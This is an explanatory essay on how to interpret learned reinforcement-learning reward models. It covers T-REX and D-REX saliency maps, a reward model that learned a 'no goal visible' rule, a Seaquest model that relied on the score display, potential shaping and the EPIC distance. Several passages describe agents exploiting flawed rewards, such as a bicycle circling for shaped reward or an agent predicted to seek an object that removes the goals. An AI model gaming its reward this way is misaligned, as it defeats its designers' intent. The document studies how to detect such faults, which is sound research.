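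The results with human rankings are another reason to distrust the Q\*bert score. Brown and colleagues showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs drawn from the same demonstrations, and trained new reward models on the majority answers. For Q\*bert, 75.9% of these labels agreed with the true ranking, yet the agent scored 66,082, about twice as much as with perfect labels. If the score measured the quality of the reward, adding errors to the labels should have lowered it. In Enduro, where only 58.6% of the labels were right, the score did fall, from 586.8 to 0.03.

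### What a high score leaves open

An agent's score depends on the game and the training algorithm as well as on the reward, and beating the demonstrations is easier when they are bad. The D-REX paper contains a theorem that makes the second point precise. Write the true reward as the learned reward plus an error, $R^*(s) = \hat R(s) + \epsilon(s)$, where $\hat R$ is a weighted sum of features and the absolute weights add up to at most 1. Let $J^*$ be the highest return that any policy can get under the true reward, and $J_D$ the average return of the demonstrations. The trained agent is certain to beat that average if

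$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any situation, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the features the agent encounters differ from those the best policy encounters. The last term covers the worst case, in which the error favours one policy and counts against the other at every step. This makes a difference of up to $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ per step, and adding up these differences with discounting gives the last term. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 200 times the largest error.

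The left-hand side grows as the demonstrations get worse, so an agent can beat weak demonstrations even with quite an inaccurate reward. T-REX's best Q\*bert demonstration scored 800. An earlier method that Brown and colleagues use for comparison started from a demonstration that scored 99,450, and the T-REX agent would have fallen far short of that.

The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. An agent may beat the demonstrations when the condition fails, so a good score doesn't show that the error is small. Very different rewards can even lead to the same behaviour.

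The scores also look better because the researchers reported the best of three training runs. They needed the true score to identify it, so someone who uses a reward model because no true score exists can't select a run this way.

A low score is just as ambiguous. In Seaquest, most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on the true score learned the same poor routine. They dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon died because they did not react to running out of oxygen. The reward in that experiment was correct by definition, so the fault lay in the policy training. Poor policy training may also have held back the D-REX agent in Seaquest. It averaged 801.0 points with a standard deviation of only 4.4, which suggests it was repeating one fixed routine.

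Another weakness is that T-REX and D-REX each learn a single reward function, although many others could explain the rankings about as well. The *D-REX Project Page* presents a later method, Bayesian REX, which produces a distribution of likely reward functions. According to the page, this distribution can help detect reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that nobody intended. A heat map of one reward function doesn't help in this way, because it contains no information about the alternatives.

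### A reward for staying alive

The sigmoid between the reward model and PPO always outputs a positive number, so the agent earns reward on every frame, however bad, and earns more in total by making the game last longer. Staying alive is also a good way to score in many Atari games. To check whether rewarding survival alone could explain its results, D-REX trained agents with the same setup but a reward of +1 for every step.

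| Game | Best demonstration | +1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,583.5 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 68.85 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 17,073.75 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

The constant-reward baseline beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and reached about three-quarters of D-REX's score in each. Its Q\*bert score was 20 times that of the best demonstration. A constant reward has a blank saliency map because no patch can change it, so in these three games an agent could outplay the demonstrator with a reward that contained no information about the screen. In Pong, the constant reward did better than the learned one, which had a readable map.

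D-REX beat the baseline in the other six games. Brown and colleagues conclude that it learned more than a bonus for staying alive. They say the heat maps support this because the maps highlight details associated with the true reward.

The scores partly support the conclusion. In Space Invaders, for example, D-REX led by 498.5 points. Its scores had a standard deviation of 501.2, but the uncertainty in its average over 20 games is only about 112 points, so luck in those games probably doesn't explain the gap. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the D-REX figure comes from the best of three runs and the paper does not report how much the runs differed.

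The widest gaps are in Enduro and Seaquest, where the baseline scored 0 and 1. According to the paper, a player can make these games last as long as they like by doing nothing, so an agent learns nothing from a reward for survival. D-REX was also given recordings of a player doing nothing, ranked at the bottom, and the baseline had no equivalent. D-REX's advantage here may come largely from this addition, and rewarding the baseline only for surviving while active might have closed much of the gap. A fairer comparison would either train D-REX without those recordings or penalize the baseline for inaction.

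The heat maps add less than the paper claims. They show that the learned rewards are not constant, since a constant reward would produce a blank map. But a model that rewards survival can also vary its output, giving a low reward whenever death is near. In Seaquest, such a model would respond to the submarine and nearby enemies, and its lowest output might come one frame before a shark hits. The published Seaquest map and the lowest-rated observation match this description, so they fit a reward for survival at least as well as a reward for scoring points.

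The Breakout map is better evidence, since it is brightest over the bricks, while the danger of losing a life depends mainly on the ball and the paddle. But the model may respond to the bricks because the number missing indicates roughly how long the player has lasted, and the training method favours rewards that rise as a game goes on. To separate survival from scoring, a researcher could collect frames equally far from the next lost life and check whether the predicted reward is higher when the player is scoring. Without a test like this, the Enduro and Seaquest scores are stronger evidence for the paper's claim than any of the maps, despite the problem with the baseline.

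### How the sigmoid can hide what the map shows

The sigmoid also weakens the link between a map and what the agent learns. If $z$ is the network's raw output, the agent receives

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{with slope } \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$$

The slope is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and about 0.0025 at $z = 6$, a hundred times smaller. The values below assume that the maps use the raw output, and they are illustrative because neither paper reports its typical size. In every row, a patch lowers the raw output by 1, so the maps would be equally bright.

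| Raw output | Agent's reward | Agent's reward with the patch | Change for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9933 | 0.0042 |

In the last row, a bright spot on the map corresponds to a change of less than half a percent in the reward the agent receives. Redrawing the map with the sigmoid included might not reveal this, because for small changes the sigmoid shrinks every difference within one observation by about the same factor. A heat map scaled to its own brightest pixel would therefore look much the same. The researcher would have to print the actual numbers to see how small the change is.

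Training does little to prevent this problem. Adding a constant to all the raw outputs changes neither the ranking loss nor the maps, but it can change the agent's reward a great deal. For example, if a model gives a good frame a raw output of 1 and a bad frame −1, the agent receives 0.731 and 0.269 after the sigmoid, a difference of 0.462. If both raw outputs are 6 higher, the agent receives 0.9991 and 0.9933, a difference of only 0.0058. One more bad frame then adds as much reward as turning about 170 bad frames into good ones.

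With raw outputs that high, the agent is in effect training on +1 per step, even though the maps show the model responding to enemies, bricks and the ball. PPO implementations often rescale their learning signal, which can amplify small differences, but this would not change how much an extra frame is worth compared with a better one. We don't know whether any of the T-REX or D-REX models were in this range. Plotting the raw outputs over a few recorded games would be enough to find out.

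## Reward models that rely on a missing goal or a score display

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues drew maps of reward models for a small gridworld and two Atari games, guessed from the maps how the models worked, and then altered the input images to test their guesses. The T-REX and D-REX researchers had published their maps without such a test. The gridworld model gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, and the Seaquest model relied on the score display.

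Every model was trained by regression on the true reward, which is easier than learning from people's judgements, so noisy labels can't explain the strange rules the models learned.

### A reward for the absence of a goal

The CoinFlipGoal gridworld is an 11 by 11 greyscale image containing an agent and a goal block. At the start of each episode, the goal appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. The reward model takes two images, the earlier state $s$ and the later state $s'$, and outputs a number $\hat R(s, s')$.

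The environment's code uses both images to compute the reward. It finds the goal in $s$, checks whether the agent is on that square in $s'$, and gives a reward of 1 if so. It needs $s$ because an agent standing on the goal hides it in $s'$.

Michaud and colleagues drew gradient saliency maps for six transitions. The gradients were far larger for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$, so small changes to $s$, the earlier picture, hardly affected the predicted reward. A model that ignores $s$ can't be computing reward the way the environment's code does. They guessed that the model instead outputs 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise.

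In CoinFlipGoal this rule works because there is only one goal, and the agent can make it disappear only by standing on it. The rule gives the same reward as the true rule for every transition up to and including the agent's arrival, so the model's predictions closely matched the true rewards. More recordings of the same kind would not have corrected the model, because nothing in them distinguishes "the agent has reached the goal" from "there is no goal in the picture".

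To tell the two rules apart, the researchers made three transitions by hand that CoinFlipGoal never produces.

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

The first two outputs fit the guess. The third doesn't quite, because the guessed rule never goes below 0. Michaud and colleagues therefore revised their description to say that the model gives a negative reward for the presence of goal blocks, rather than a positive one for their absence. It seems to start from about 1 and subtract something for the goals it detects. Its training examples contained at most one goal, so training did not determine what it should output for two or twenty.

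The maps alone could not have revealed this, because they left out the sign of each gradient. A signed map might have hinted at it, depending on whether the goal was lighter or darker than the floor. But it would still have shown the effects of tiny changes to pictures with at most one goal, and the surprising behaviour appeared in pictures with many goals.

One part of the guess, that the model ignores $s$, is less certain. These tests don't confirm it separately, because adding or removing a goal in the environment changes $s$ and $s'$ together. The small gradients don't prove it either, because a function can be flat around one input and still change a lot further away. Deleting the goal from one picture at a time would have tested this directly.

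### A wrong rule that trained good agents

The researchers then built a second environment, TwoGoals, with a goal in each of the two corners. The agent again gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The model trained on CoinFlipGoal instead output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values everywhere else.

Michaud and colleagues trained some PPO agents on the true reward and others on the learned one. The agents trained on the learned reward still earned almost the same true returns as the others in both environments.

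This success depended on the model's output being slightly lower with two goals in view than with one, a detail that only the third hand-made test had revealed. If the model had followed the guessed rule exactly, a TwoGoals agent would have had nothing to learn from, because one goal stays visible when the agent covers the other and the reward would have been 0 on every step. The small gap in the actual model's output was enough to guide the agent. The model was not simply counting goals either, since one minus the number of visible goals would give −1 with both in view, and the actual output was only "slightly negative". Nobody designed the gap or could have predicted it from the maps. Michaud and colleagues write that learned reward functions can sometimes "get lucky" in this way.

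To show how the learned reward could fail, the researchers imagine an object that removes every goal block from the environment once the agent reaches it. The learned reward would lead the agent to this object. If the episode then continued, the agent would collect a learned reward of about 1 on every step for being in an empty room, while its true return would be 0. The researchers did not build this environment, so the failure is a prediction, but a fairly safe one because the model had already given an output close to 1 with no goal in the picture in the first hand-made test.

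This is a good reason to inspect reward models directly. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions evaluating a reward model by the behaviour of the resulting policy. Anyone who used only that method here would have seen good agents in two environments and approved a model that rewards destroying the goal.

However, the experiment also shows that a wrong output is a poor forecast of a bad agent. In TwoGoals the model gave the wrong number for reaching a goal, which was the only event that mattered, and the agents reached the goals anyway. Michaud and colleagues describe their techniques as conservative because they pick up major differences between rewards along with many irrelevant ones. (The mathematics of equivalent rewards explains why some large differences have no effect on behaviour.)

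### Why Seaquest's score display gives the reward away

In the Atari experiments, the true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. The reward model took four frames at a time as input, and the researchers made its saliency maps by blurring parts of those frames.

The Breakout maps were brightest at the ball, which makes sense because a brick can break only when the ball is close and moving towards it. If the ball is elsewhere, the model can safely predict 0. In Seaquest, however, the score display affected the output more consistently than any other region.

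Both games show a score, but only one model used it, because the games differ in when they update the number on the screen. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which describes the standard software for turning Atari games into reinforcement learning tasks, defines the reward as typically the difference in score between frames. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reports that the software reads this score from the game's working memory. The reward therefore doesn't depend on the digits on the screen, which can change at a different time.

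Let $c_t$ be the score in memory at step $t$ and $d_t$ the score on the screen. Leaving aside the conversion to 0 or 1, the reward is

$$r_t = c_t - c_{t-1}$$

Seaquest updates its display immediately, so $d_t = c_t$. Breakout updates it one step late, so $d_t = c_{t-1}$. The change in the display between the last two frames is then

$$d_t - d_{t-1} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{in Seaquest} \\ r_{t-1} & \text{in Breakout} \end{cases}$$

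In Seaquest, the change in the score display is what the model has to predict. The model doesn't need to read the digits, since any change in those pixels means a reward. In Breakout, the change shows the reward for the previous step, which is no longer useful, so the model has to rely on something else, most likely the ball.

The Breakout map therefore looks sensible partly because the game doesn't update its score immediately. If it did, the reward model would probably have used the score as well. The researchers treated the two games the same way, and without the maps they would have had little reason to suspect that one model had learned something about the game while the other relied on a shortcut.

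The one-step delay also wouldn't stop a Breakout model trained on comparisons from using the score display, even though the regression model couldn't use it. A model trained on comparisons only has to get the total for each clip right. Christiano and colleagues used 25-step clips for Atari, and the T-REX clips were longer. Over that many steps, a score display that lags by one step gives almost the same total as the true reward, because the two can differ only at the ends of the clip.

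Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a model could "in theory" use the score display to infer the reward trivially, so they covered the score with a black background in all seven of their Atari games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. Three years later, the Seaquest map showed that the risk they had guarded against was real. Michaud and colleagues also conclude that researchers testing reward learning on Atari should remove the score.

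### What happened when the score was hidden

To test the maps, Michaud and colleagues took the models they had trained with the score visible and ran them on games without it. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's output became far noisier. Both results are what one would expect from the maps.

The Seaquest result confirms that the display matters to the model, but it doesn't fully confirm that the model only detects changes in the digits. If it did, hiding them should have produced a flat line at 0, because a blank area never changes. The noise suggests either that the model also uses other parts of the screen, or that a missing score is so unlike the training pictures that it disrupts the network's calculations. Two tests could separate these possibilities. Freezing the display at an ordinary score would remove the information while keeping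 the picture familiar. Changing the digits when the player has hit nothing would show whether a change alone is enough to produce a reward.

The researchers also trained PPO agents for 10 million steps in each version of the two games, using either the true reward or the learned one. The table gives the agents' returns under the true reward, with percentages added for comparison.

| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
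|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

In Seaquest, the return of an agent trained on the learned reward fell only 24%, from 712.0 to 540.0, after the reward model lost its main source of information. Michaud and colleagues take this as another case in which the model's outputs change a great deal but the agent still learns something useful.

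That may be right, but the table is weak evidence that the damaged reward model caused the drop from 712.0 to 540.0. Hiding the score also lowered the returns of agents trained on the true reward, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest, and it can't have damaged the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display. The agents themselves may have used the display when choosing actions, or the results may simply vary a lot between training runs. The table gives a single number for each combination and no measure of spread, so it's hard to tell.

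The Breakout agent trained on the learned reward lost 37% of its return, more than the Seaquest agent did, even though hiding the score had not changed the Breakout model's predictions. Judging by these returns alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that the Breakout model, not the Seaquest model, relied on the score.

Seaquest is also an easy test. The D-REX agent scored about 801 in nearly every game, apparently by repeating one routine, so a return of 540.0 doesn't require a reward model that closely reflects what happens in the game. A noisy reward can still encourage a simple routine such as frequent shooting if the noise is mostly unrelated to the agent's actions and averages out over many steps. If the agent can influence the noise, it may learn to produce more of it instead.

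The paper gives too little attention to the Breakout result in the first row of the table. The Breakout model had the sensible map and predicted rewards at the right times on recorded play, but the agent trained on it earned only 39% as much as one trained on the true reward. One possible reason is that the model learned from an expert's play, while a beginner trained on it gets into many situations that an expert never does. The paper's maps and predictions don't show how the model behaves in those situations.

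### Using maps to choose what to test

Researchers draw a map first and alter the input afterwards mostly because it saves work. A map is quick to make and covers the whole picture, while a person has to think up and construct each altered input. In Atari, a map narrows the search to a few regions worth altering.

The Seaquest case shows why the second step is necessary, since a score display can light up for reasons that have little to do with the score. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared several kinds of saliency map on 50 agents for each of three custom versions of Pong. Gradient and occlusion maps put more weight on the agent's displayed score than maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output back through the network one layer at a time. The suggested reason is that the first two kinds of map are blurry.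 When the paddle is close to the top wall, where the score is, some of the brightness that belongs to the paddle may spill over onto the digits. Those networks were policies, but a blurry map of a reward model could go wrong in the same way. (*Exploratory Not Explanatory* tests score saliency in agents for another game, Amidar, by changing the displayed score.)

Hiding the Seaquest score ruled out the possibility that the brightness over the digits was entirely spillover from a nearby submarine. If it had been, removing the digits should have made little difference to the predicted reward.

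The more elaborate methods that Michaud and colleagues tried and found poor were:

- integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank or neutral input to the real one
- Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse map from a late convolutional layer with a detailed gradient map
- DeepLift, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input and divides the difference among the inputs
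- Shapley values, an idea from game theory that averages how much each input adds when combined with different sets of the others

They give no examples or measurements of these failures, so we don't know whether the maps were unfaithful or just hard to read. The difference matters because a researcher who tries six methods and keeps the two with the most sensible maps may be selecting for maps that match expectations. The danger seems limited here, because the maps they kept showed two things they didn't expect, and tests with altered inputs largely confirmed them. It would still have been useful to know whether integrated gradients, for example, also highlighted the Seaquest score.

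The paper ends by warning that these methods could give people a "false sense of security", because they can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to. This is slightly at odds with calling the methods conservative. A conservative safety check would raise false alarms but rarely miss a real fault, and the experiments don't show that these methods rarely miss faults. The researchers knew the true reward in every environment, which made a wrong rule easy to recognise, and the pictures were very simple. In the gridworld, a person can think of most of the relevant changes in a few minutes, but in a realistic task the dangerous input may be one that nobody thinks to try.

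### Later work on score displays and altered inputs

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment directly. Some later work has used the advice about hiding the score or the idea of explaining a reward with altered inputs.

Adam Gleave, one of the three authors, also worked on seals, a set of environments for testing reward learning. The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes removing side channels, meaning unintended sources of information about the reward, such as the displayed score and the ends of episodes. An episode that ends when the player dies reveals that something bad has happened, even if the screen shows nothing unusual. The seals code includes a tool that covers chosen rectangles of the screen, in black by default, to hide a score or a count of enemy ships.

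The tool helps only if researchers use it, and most of the project's Atari environments still show the score, according to the project's page, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*. An occlusion map could help researchers choose which rectangles to mask by showing whether a model still responds to part of the dashboard after the obvious numbers are removed.

The question still matters because researchers continue to fit Atari reward models to true rewards. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) does this in a study of world models, networks that predict how a game will continue. A separate network predicts whether each step brings a reward of −1, 0 or +1. The researchers choose among versions of it by precision on positive rewards, the share of predicted positive rewards that are real.

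In a game like Seaquest with the score visible, a reward model that relies on the score could have almost perfect precision on recorded play, so precision would not reveal the problem. The model might then fail on frames generated by a world model, where the digits may change at the wrong moment or not at all. Testing it on recorded games with the score frozen would be an easy check before using it on generated frames.

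Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, extend the use of altered inputs from hand-edited pictures to generated behaviour. Their method takes a stretch of recorded behaviour and generates an alternative that starts from the same situation but continues with different actions. It then shows a person both stretches with the average reward the model gives each. The paper describes the work of Michaud and colleagues as the only earlier attempt to interpret deep, learned reward functions, but this description overlooks the T-REX and D-REX maps.

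One of their reasons for using whole stretches of behaviour is that changing a single state can create a situation that no sequence of actions would produce. All three hand-made gridworld transitions are like this, since CoinFlipGoal always has exactly one goal. The concern is reasonable, because a network's output on an impossible picture may never matter to an agent. But in CoinFlipGoal, only the impossible pictures exposed the wrong rule. The model gives the correct reward on every realistic route to the goal, so comparing those routes would have missed the error. Realistic alternatives are better for finding faults that an agent could exploit in the current environment, while impossible ones can reveal what would go wrong if the environment changed.

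*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more recent evidence on the gap between a map and a test, using two reward models based on language models that score written answers. Each model computes the reward as a weighted sum over the network's last internal state. That state is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, so each part's contribution to the reward can be calculated. Nadaf compared these contributions with the results of an intervention called activation patching, which replaces one part's activity on a better answer with its activity on a worse answer, or the reverse, and measures how much the reward changes.

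The two measures did not agree. Across about 695 pairs of answers per model, their average rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would mean they ranked the parts identically and 0 would mean no relationship. A part with a large calculated contribution was therefore no more likely than others to have a large effect when changed, and in the first model it was somewhat less likely. Nadaf suggests that when one part changes, others may compensate, and that they have many ways to do so when the model outputs a single number.

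These were parts of a language model, not regions of a game screen, and a contribution score differs from an occlusion map, which already involves changing the input. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from the gridworld and Seaquest, where the tests mostly supported the maps. We can't tell from two successes in simple environments how often a hypothesis drawn from a reward model's saliency map would hold up when tested.

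## Different maps for rewards that teach the same behaviour

Even when a test confirms what a map suggests, the highlighted feature may make no difference to how an agent behaves. Many reward functions share the same optimal policies, which are those that collect the most reward in the long run. Two such reward functions can depend on different parts of the screen, and their saliency maps will then look different even though the best way to play is the same. This can happen because an agent adds up rewards over time, and the effects of some highlighted features can cancel in the sum.

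### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra reward to guide an agent towards a goal, and it is easy to do this badly. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, each of those moves earns a net 2 points, while a move back still loses only 1. The bicycle then earns more points by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle did this, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

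Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without this side effect. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, and $\gamma = 1$. A forward move still has a reward of 2, but a move back now has a reward of −4. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

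The general proof adds up the extra payments over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if play never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends on the starting state, which the agent doesn't control. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount and keeps their ranking the same. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

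According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes to a reward that are guaranteed, without further assumptions about the environment, not to lead to worse policies. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call two rewards equivalent if multiplying one by a positive number and then adding potential shaping gives the other.

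The gridworld reward that was wrong but trained good agents roughly fits this definition. Its output was about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, which is close to the true reward scaled down and shifted.

### What shaping does to a map

Differentiating the shaped reward shows what happens to gradient saliency:

$$\frac{\partial R'}{\partial s'} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'} + \gamma\,\nabla\Phi(s'), \qquad \frac{\partial R'}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s} - \nabla\Phi(s)$$

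Shaping adds $\gamma$ times the gradient of the potential to the map for the later picture. The theorem doesn't limit how steep the potential can be, so shaping can make the map arbitrarily bright at any part of the picture.

Take a Breakout reward $R$ that is 1 when a brick breaks and 0 otherwise, and that ignores the paddle. Let $p$ be the paddle's position, from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right, and let $\Phi = c\,p$. The shaped reward is

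$$R' = R + \gamma c\,p' - c\,p$$

and its derivative with respect to the new paddle position $p'$ is $\gamma c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 9.9 for $c = 10$ and 990 for $c = 1{,}000$. For $c = 10$, moving the paddle from 0.4 to 0.5 pays 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95, almost as much as breaking a brick. Moving it back costs 1.04. Over endless play that starts with the paddle at 0.4, these payments always add up to −4, whatever the agent does.

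The map of this reward would be faithful, because the paddle's position does change the output. A counterfactual input with the paddle moved would confirm this. A viewer would still be wrong to conclude that the agent will favour the right-hand side of the screen.

Shaping can also remove brightness. If a reward depends only on the later picture, $R = f(s')$, then choosing $\Phi = -f/\gamma$ gives

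$$R' = f(s') - f(s') + \frac{f(s)}{\gamma} = \frac{f(s)}{\gamma}$$

The map for $s'$ is now blank, and the saliency appears in the map for $s$ instead. Michaud and colleagues learned something about how their gridworld model computed its output by comparing its two maps, but the comparison alone couldn't show what the reward encouraged. Occlusion maps have the same weakness, because masking something in $s'$ changes the shaped reward by an extra $\gamma$ times the change in potential.

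Whether a real reward model contains much shaping depends partly on its training data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts:

- Comparisons of complete trajectories, under the Bradley-Terry model, leave open any shaping that gives all starting states the same potential.
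- Comparisons of fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition. This relies on very flexible comparisons, such as a single transition against an empty clip.
- Demonstrations from an expert who chooses better actions more often, but not always, leave open all potential shaping.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for demonstrations to a more general mathematical setting. It again finds that demonstrations identify the reward only up to shaping and changes in cases the expert never meets.

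T-REX falls between comparing complete trajectories and comparing fragments, because it compares clips but labels them by the ranking of whole games. Two T-REX models could probably fit the same rankings about equally well with different amounts of shaping, and so have different maps. Shaping is less of a concern for the models of Michaud and colleagues, because regression on true rewards sets a target for each transition in the training data. However, T-REX passes the raw output through a sigmoid, and the theorem applies to the reward the agent receives, so shaping the raw output would not leave the optimal policies exactly the same.

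Human judgements may also add shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that people tend to reward progress towards a goal as well as reaching it. A model trained on such judgements may respond strongly to signs of progress, and a map cannot distinguish those signs from the goal.

### Small changes that matter

The size of the difference between two reward functions doesn't determine whether it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent chooses once between three states, A, B and C, with rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.

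| Change | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | A |
| Add 0.02 to B | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0 | B |
| Add 0.50 to C | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | A |
| Multiply everything by 100 | 100 | 99 | 0 | A |

The change of 0.02 is the smallest in the table and the only one that alters the choice. If an irrelevant object on the screen caused it, a map made by masking the object would show it at 2% of the brightness of a feature worth a full point, and a viewer would probably miss it. Multiplying the reward by 100 makes every derivative 100 times larger without affecting any choice. This scaling is easier to deal with than shaping, because a map scaled to its own brightest pixel looks the same before and after.

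Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the person's last choice, instead of B. A saliency map can't predict this, since it contains no ranking of the options.

### Rewards that see a single state

The shaping term depends on two states, $s$ and $s'$, but a T-REX model takes in only one observation at a time. Skalse and colleagues note that such a restriction usually reduces the available shaping but doesn't eliminate it.

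For the shaped reward to depend on $s'$ alone, the shaping term must be the same for every state $s$ that can lead to $s'$, so all those states need the same potential. In a gridworld where the agent can stand still or step to a neighbouring square, it can reach each square from that square itself or from any of its neighbours. All connected squares must therefore have the same potential, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

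Atari observations allow much more, because each one contains the four latest frames, so it shares three with the next. If the potential depends only on the newest frame in $s$, the network can read that frame from $s'$, where it is the second newest. The paddle example therefore works with a single observation. The paddle's position would have a saliency of $\gamma c$ in the newest frame and $c$ in the one before it.

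A researcher could easily test this by covering the paddle in all four frames at once. T-REX's patch covers one frame at a time, so the paddle would look bright in both frames. With all four covered, the two effects would nearly cancel, provided the paddle had barely moved. If the model instead rewarded the paddle's position, its predicted reward would still change.

Adding a constant causes a different problem. With the same potential $k$ everywhere, shaping adds $(\gamma - 1)k$ to every reward. In play that never ends, this changes the total by the same amount for all policies. But when games differ in length, the constant is added more times in a longer game. Suppose, without discounting, that a 10-step game earns 3 points and a 100-step game earns 1. Adding 0.1 per step changes these totals to 4 and 11, so the agent now prefers the longer game. If both games lasted 50 steps, each total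 would rise by 5 and the order would stay the same. The agents that outplayed some Atari demonstrations with a reward of +1 per step were trained on a constant alone.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the shaping theorem doesn't protect against this. If a game ends after $N$ steps, shaping changes its total by

$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

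and the first term no longer vanishes. It depends on when and where the game ends, which the agent can influence. In his example, one final state pays 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another pays 100 and has a potential of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the agent picks the wrong ending. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a game ends.

For a constant of +1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, this remedy gives a reward of 100 instead of 1 on the last step, so every game gains the same discounted total of 100, whatever its length. Without that final reward, the constant can change how the agent plays. A map can therefore highlight shaping that has no effect on the best play while showing nothing for a constant that changes it.

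### EPIC, a distance that ignores equivalent differences

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing rewards in a way that discounts harmless differences. Their EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) starts by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbf{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random and independently. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, the first term falls and the term $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by the same amount. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

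$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the distance between two equivalent rewards is 0.

The paper illustrates this with heat maps of four rewards in a 3 by 3 gridworld. The maps show the rewards themselves, not saliency, but they are just as easy to misread. Sparse and Dense look different, yet their EPIC distance is 0 because one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other. Path and Cliff have an EPIC distance of 0.27, but they have the same optimal policy as long as every move works, so an agent trained without slipping would not have revealed the difference. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 point to stay away from a penalty of 4.

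EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, an optimal policy for $\hat R$ loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

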